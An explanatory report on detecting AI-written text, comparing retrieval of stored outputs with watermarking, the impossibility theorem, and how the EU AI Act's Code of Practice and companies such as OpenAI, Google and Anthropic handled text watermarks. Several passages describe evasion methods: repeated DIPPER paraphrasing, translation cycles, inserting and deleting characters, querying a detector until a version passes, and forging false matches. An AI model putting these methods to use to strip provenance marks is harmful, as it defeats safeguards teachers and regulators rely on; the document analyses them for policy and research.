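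Kirchenbauer and colleagues compared BM25 retrieval with their own watermark. On 1,000-token texts that DIPPER or GPT-3.5 had paraphrased in full, retrieval did as well as the watermark or better. The watermark did better when they pasted AI-written passages into a human-written document and only 10% or 25% of the result came from the model. A watermark detector can look for the stretch with the most green tokens, but the retrieval method compared the whole document, and the human-written part lowered its similarity to any stored output. Watermark detection improves with longer documents, but retrieval didn't reliably do so. A provider could search for each paragraph separately, but each additional search would increase the chance of a false match.

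### The impossibility theorem

While Krishna's team proposed retrieval, Sadasivan and colleagues argued that reliable detection would become impossible as models improved. Their argument uses total variation distance (TV), which measures how much two sources of text differ. For any set of texts, such as all those that contain a certain phrase, there is a probability that an AI text belongs to it and a probability that a human text does. TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all possible sets. It is 0 if the two sources are equally likely to produce any given text and 1 if they never produce the same text.

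The texts that a detector flags are also a set, so its detection rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. Averaging this limit over all false positive rates gives a ceiling on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.2, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, where 0.5 is random guessing. At a 1% false positive rate, no detector could catch more than 21% of AI texts. Catching 90% at that rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

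The theorem holds for any two sources of text, but it implies that detection must eventually fail only if TV shrinks as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues estimated TV for four sizes of GPT-2 and found that the larger models' text was closer to human web text. But TV is extremely hard to measure for real language, so they sorted the whole vocabulary into five groups and compared only sequences of groups, which discards almost everything about the wording. The human readers who misjudged only one of 300 articles in 2025 are evidence against the assumption that TV shrinks. The theorem applies to people as well as software, so they could not have been that accurate unless TV was close to 1 for articles of that kind.

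The theorem doesn't cover retrieval, which uses a record of past outputs as well as the text itself. If a model wrote exactly as people do, so that TV was 0, nothing in a passage's style could reveal where it came from. But a 300-token passage that matched a stored output word for word would almost certainly have come from the model, because a person is very unlikely to write the same 300 tokens by chance. Krishna and colleagues say that their method "directly contradicts" the impossibility result. They also say that the proof doesn't apply to retrieval, which is more accurate, since the theorem remains true of detectors that have no record of past outputs.

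*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives a separate reply that needs no database. The ceiling above applies to a single text, but someone checking whether a program runs a social media account can collect many posts, and small differences add up across them. If the posts are independent and all come from the same source, the TV between whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of posts grows. At a single-text TV of 0.1, the AUROC ceiling is about 0.6 for one text but approaches 1 with enough texts. The number needed grows with 1/TV², so when the single-text TV is half as large, detection requires about four times as many texts.

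In one of their experiments, giving a simple classifier two texts instead of one raised its AUROC from 0.73 to 0.97. If the classifier's scores follow a bell curve, a second text should raise it only to about 0.81, so something else in the set-up probably contributed. Having more texts does make detection easier, but that is of little use to a teacher with one essay from each student.

### Repeated paraphrasing

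Sadasivan's group also tested retrieval by storing 1,000 news-style passages from OPT-1.3B in a database and having DIPPER paraphrase them up to five times, the same attack they used on watermarks. Retrieval still detected almost all of the passages after one round, but its accuracy fell from about 100% to below 60% after five. When the attacker could query the detector and keep whichever of the five versions scored lowest, accuracy was close to 50%. A database of only 1,000 texts should be easy to search, so retrieval would probably do worse with a larger, more realistic one.

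The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger drop of 75%, which doesn't match the current version of Sadasivan's paper. It also gives two possible explanations for the result. Five rounds of rewriting may have changed the meaning so much that the text was no longer a paraphrase, in which case the attacker has evaded detection but no longer has the text they wanted. Or the meaning may have survived and the search failed to match it, in which case a better search method could recover some of the lost accuracy.

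The available evidence doesn't settle whether the paraphrases that evaded retrieval kept their meaning. Paid raters' scores for DIPPER's fifth-round paraphrases suggest that much of the meaning usually survives, though the raters gave a perfect 5 to only 35% of the paraphrases across all rounds. They also judged versions of only 20 passages, which came from a different model, OPT-13B. Nobody rated the texts that had evaded retrieval, so the worst paraphrases may account for many of the misses.

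### Who could use it, and at what risk

A provider can search only its own records. A teacher who doesn't know which chatbot a student used would have to ask every provider, and each additional search raises the chance of a false match. With ten services, each with an independent false positive rate of 1%, nearly 10% of honest essays would be falsely flagged at least once. Retrieval also can't cover models that people run on their own computers, because no company sees the output. Krishna and colleagues reply that watermarking has the same problem, since users of an open model can generate text without the watermark. They also reply that most major providers kept their models behind their own services, but this point has become weaker as open models have improved.

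Privacy is a more direct objection, because even a service that answers only yes or no reveals something about what other people have asked a chatbot to write. Someone who suspected that a colleague had used one to draft a resignation letter could submit a guess at the letter and see whether it matched. Krishna's team suggest limiting access to verified users such as teachers, restricting the number of queries and removing private details. Limiting access would also make it harder for attackers to test paraphrases until one passed, but it would shut out most readers who want to check an article.

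Sadasivan and colleagues object to storing the conversations at all. Krishna's team answer that providers already store them, and that OpenAI kept chats for 30 days to monitor abuse even when users had turned off their history. But a 30-day record would be of limited use, because a student could generate an essay five weeks before the deadline.

European data protection law also gives people the right to have their personal data deleted, which a student could use to remove the evidence. Krishna and colleagues believe the law would allow a temporary exception for detection, citing its provisions for freedom of expression and legal claims. Ghosal and colleagues expect retrieval to be feasible only in some jurisdictions, but suggest that courts could also use it when a party to a case requests access to a provider's records.

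Models sometimes recite famous passages from their training data, such as the Gettysburg Address, and a database search would then wrongly identify the original text as AI-generated. Krishna's team propose searching the training data too, and treating a passage found in both the database and the training data as a recitation.

That remedy wouldn't help a student whose own essay had passed through the chatbot. Sadasivan and colleagues showed that anyone can create a false match by asking the model to paraphrase a person's text. The provider stores the paraphrase, which the original then resembles. This worked every time in their tests. Searching only outputs stored before the deadline would prevent a teacher from creating a false match after collecting the essays. It wouldn't protect a student who wrote an essay unaided and then asked the chatbot to correct the grammar, because the corrected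 version would already be in the database when the student handed in the original.

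## What the finding meant for rules on watermarking text

Krishna and colleagues thought that governments would give AI companies a reason to adopt a defence like theirs. They cited the European Union's draft AI Act and the voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made at the White House in July 2023. The White House commitments were weak support for a text defence, because the companies promised watermarks or similar marks only for "audio or visual content". The AI Act covered text too, and in August 2026 it began requiring providers to mark AI-generated text. By then the people writing the detailed rules knew that rewording could remove a text watermark and had to decide how much to require of such watermarks.

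### Why OpenAI waited and Google went ahead

OpenAI tested a text watermark years before it offered one to customers. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls devising the early watermark at OpenAI in autumn 2022 and working with a colleague who built and tested it. He writes that OpenAI's leaders decided not to release it, mostly because they feared losing customers to a rival that didn't watermark its text.

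OpenAI gave technical reasons when it discussed the watermark publicly in August 2024. The company wrote that the mark withstood "localized tampering, such as paraphrasing", but that people could defeat it by running the whole text through a translation system, having another generative model reword it, or asking for a special character between every two words and then deleting the characters. Deleting them changes the tokens that the mark on each word depends on. OpenAI used "paraphrasing" to mean small local edits. DIPPER rewords text with another generative model, which is one of the methods OpenAI said could defeat the mark, so the company's account agrees with the DIPPER results.

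OpenAI also worried that watermarking could harm honest users. A spokesperson quoted in BTW Media's *OpenAI's text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text* said it could "disproportionately impact groups like non-English speakers", who might face suspicion for using a chatbot as a writing aid.

Google went ahead with watermarking text from its Gemini chatbot, using a system called SynthID-Text. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) described the system in October 2024 in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. It chooses tokens through a tournament. In a simple version, the model draws eight candidate tokens from its usual probabilities, and three secret rules are applied in turn, each eliminating half of the remaining candidates, leaving one. The team compared users' feedback on nearly 20 million Gemini responses, with and without the watermark, and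 found no loss of quality.

Google published code for the watermarking method but let few people check text for Gemini's watermark. Aaronson calls the decision to watermark admirable but says the restriction limited how useful the watermark was to his academic colleagues, who kept asking him how to tell whether students were cheating.

Aaronson had hoped that California would remove the commercial risk by making every company watermark at once. The state's AI Transparency Act of 2024 requires hidden marks in images, video and audio, but not text. The US has no federal requirement to watermark AI content, according to the think tank CEPA. China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, do cover text, but they rely on a visible notice and an identifier in the file's metadata, and only encourage watermarks. Someone can remove both the notice and the identifier without a paraphraser by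 copying only the words into a new document.

### Article 50(2) and the Code of Practice

Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, companies that provide generative AI systems must ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", taking costs and the state of the art into account. The duty does not apply when a system only assists with standard editing or leaves the user's input substantially unchanged. Under the feasibility clause, a provider does not break the law merely by using a watermark that a paraphraser can remove, if nobody knows how to build one that survives paraphrasing.

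The duty took effect on 2 August 2026 for new systems. An amending regulation gave providers whose systems were already on the EU market until 2 December (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). The later deadline applied to most of the chatbots people used that summer.

The Act doesn't specify how to mark text. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 June 2026, sets out measures for doing so. Signing it is voluntary. According to the Commission, companies that sign can use these measures to demonstrate compliance, while others have to persuade national authorities that their own methods are adequate.

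Signatories must normally mark content with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Metadata is a record attached to a file, so it works for text in a PDF or a Word document. Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply or a paragraph pasted into an email, has no file to carry the record. The drafters therefore accept a watermark alone for this kind of text, but paraphrasing weakens watermarks.

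The watermark is compulsory for free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words, though the drafters concede that it may be less reliable at that length than on very long text. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Kalina Bontcheva, who chaired the working group on providers, told Euractiv that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers. The drafters expect to lower it as methods improve.

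Signatories commit, as far as technically feasible, to marks robust enough to keep their intended performance under "typical processing operations". The drafters' examples include replacing words, "translation cycles" (translating a text into another language and back) and paraphrasing, which Krishna's team called an attack. Signatories must also test against deliberate removal, which the drafters class separately as malicious behaviour.

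The drafters set no minimum detection rate after paraphrasing. Until recognised benchmarks exist, each company tests its own watermark by its own methods and reports the results, subject to review by the authorities. A company whose watermark mostly disappears when DIPPER rewrites a text could still comply if it showed that other companies could do no better.

Signatories also promise not to sell or promote tools whose purpose is to get around the marks. That would rule out a signatory's own "humaniser", but not a general chat model that rewords any text people give it.

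Detection tools must normally be free and open to anyone who may see the content. For watermarks in free-form text, however, providers may restrict the tool to verified experts, because it may give misleading or low-confidence results. These experts include researchers, journalists, fact-checkers, regulators and educational organisations, so a parent or an employer might have no right to access. The drafters intend the restriction to last only until better detectors exist.

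The Code's drafters were more doubtful about methods that need no mark, such as DetectGPT and the trained classifiers, which the Code calls forensic detection. They judged these methods not mature enough to meet the Act's requirements, so providers may offer them only as an optional extra.

By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together. They can do this through a shared detector, a common way of sending queries, or a publicly readable "signpost" in the text showing which company's detector to use. A signpost would save a teacher from trying every company's detector, but only if it survived paraphrasing too.

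### What became of logging

As the experts revised the Code, they weakened its provision on logging, the record-keeping behind the retrieval method. The first draft, of December 2025, called for logging "where necessary". In March 2026 they made it optional, and it stayed optional in the final version. The final version says that logging may be appropriate for text, but that for audio and images it may be better to store condensed descriptions of the content. It also says that a provider cannot meet the requirements by logging alone.

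Krishna's team wanted a complete record to be the main defence against paraphrasing. But under the Code, a signatory that keeps logs must give users, including the people typing the prompts, control over what it records and for how long, and must delete the logs once they have served their purpose. A student planning to hand in a chatbot's essay could presumably keep it out of the log, and a teacher's search would then miss it.

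The privacy conditions address a problem the Commission already knew about. Puccetti (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, a study written under contract for the EU, rated logging as highly as watermarking for detecting AI text but warned that it conflicts with the right to deletion. For general-purpose chatbots, he recommended watermarks and metadata, with logging as a possible addition, which is close to what the drafters settled on.

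Puccetti lists the DIPPER paper as the only example of logging in his summary of established techniques. The European Commission says that the drafting process took expert studies of this kind into account. The proposal was therefore in material available to the drafters, but this does not show that it shaped the Code. Logging was already in the December draft, a month before Puccetti completed his manuscript, and the part of the Code for providers cites no research papers.

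Another paper has a more direct personal link to the provider rules. In *Generative AI models should include detection mechanisms*, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2023) argued that no organisation should release a foundation model to the public without showing that it had a reliable way to detect the model's output. Puccetti lists that paper among those recommending logging, and Dino Pedreschi later became a vice-chair of the group that wrote the rules, but this doesn't establish where the clause came from.

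### Who has signed and who marks text

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the provider section, according to a list kept by the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list. The Act still applies to companies that have not signed if they offer their systems in the EU.

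Anthropic announced a watermark for text from its Claude models on 11 August. According to Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, the watermark uses a version of SynthID-Text and covers every Claude model released after 2 August, whether people use it through the chatbot or through other companies' software. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, reports that Anthropic applies the mark worldwide and says it survives copying and light editing. Aaronson understood that anyone would be able to check for it, though Anthropic was still working on the detection service when he wrote.

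OpenAI took a narrower approach, announcing on 5 October that it would watermark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex in the EU over the following weeks. Elsewhere the mark is off by default, although business customers who use OpenAI's programming interface can turn it on. An essay that ChatGPT writes for a student in Toronto will therefore normally carry no mark. Only approved researchers and expert organisations can apply to use the detector. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026), OpenAI called text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

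The company's test results support this. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, at a target false positive rate of 1%, the company's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones. Rates were substantially lower for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. Rijo also reports that detection fell to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed, which is about how much editing Kirchenbauer's group had expected it would take to remove their own watermark.

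A 1% false positive rate may also be too high for a company with hundreds of millions of users. Puccetti notes that such a company might want to flag fewer than one human text in a million. If the detector's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread for marked and unmarked text, OpenAI's figures imply that at that stricter rate the detector would catch about 6% of 200-token passages and 22% of 400-token ones. The calculation is rough, but it suggests that the Code's 200-token threshold works only for users who can tolerate a fair number of false alarms.

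### Whether a removable mark is worth requiring

Aaronson supports watermarking, although he lists ways around it, including paraphrasing with an open model. He recommends an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argues that watermarks will do more good than harm because many people won't bother to remove them. The think tank Brookings likewise considers it realistic to make evasion harder, so that most AI content from popular models can be identified. It expects watermarks to be of limited use where the stakes are high.

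Critics reply that the people who most need to be caught will remove the watermark. One reader of Aaronson's blog objected that watermarks "don't stop any real criminals". Watermarking may also give false assurance if people start to assume that any text without a watermark was written by a person.

An invented example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 essays, of which students wrote 800 and a watermarked chatbot wrote 200. The detector catches 80% of the 100 chatbot essays that are unaltered, but only 10% of the 100 that a second model has reworded. With a false positive rate of 1%, it flags 98 essays, and the chatbot wrote 90 of them. The chatbot also wrote 110 of the 902 essays that pass, or 12%, compared with 20% of all 1,000. Of those 110, 90 had been reworded, so most students who disguise their essays avoid detection. The teacher can treat a flag as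 fairly strong evidence that the chatbot wrote an essay, but learns little from a pass.

Better watermarks might reduce that last number, but Puccetti describes a 2024 proof by Zhang and colleagues that an attacker can remove any watermark if the attacker can judge the quality of a text and make small changes that preserve that quality. After many such changes, the text is close to a random choice from all the good answers to the prompt, and the watermark is gone. The proof guarantees only that the result is still a good answer. It may not say the same thing as the original, so the proof does not rule out watermarks that survive a faithful paraphrase.

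A watermark that survives editing can also be misused. Someone can take a harmless answer and change a few words to make it defamatory, and the provider's mark will still appear to prove where the text came from. Puccetti concludes that there is a trade-off between robustness and resistance to forgery, and that no existing method meets all the Act's requirements.

Some writers objected that any watermark must make the text worse because it influences the choice of words. The Apple commentator John Gruber made this case against Anthropic. Aaronson answers that a chatbot already picks at random among many wordings that are about equally good, and that a scheme like his changes only where the random numbers come from. This is a good reply for schemes of that type, but it works less well for the green-list watermark of 2023, which alters the probabilities of words.

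Ball complains that ordinary readers gain nothing from a mark that only a detector can find, when most of them can't use the detector. The Act separately requires a visible label on AI-generated text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. In *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, Stan (2026) points out the odd result that a newspaper can print an article written entirely by AI without a label, while an email that Claude only proofread carries a watermark, even though the Act exempts that kind of help.

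The law firm ArentFox Schiff explains in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words* that the more a model rewrites, the stronger the watermark. Correcting a few commas leaves little trace because it gives the model little choice of words, while rewriting most of the sentences leaves much more, even if all the ideas are the writer's own. A student who writes an essay in a second language and asks Claude to fix the English is therefore more likely to be flagged than a fluent classmate who asks for the same help, much as OpenAI feared in 2024.
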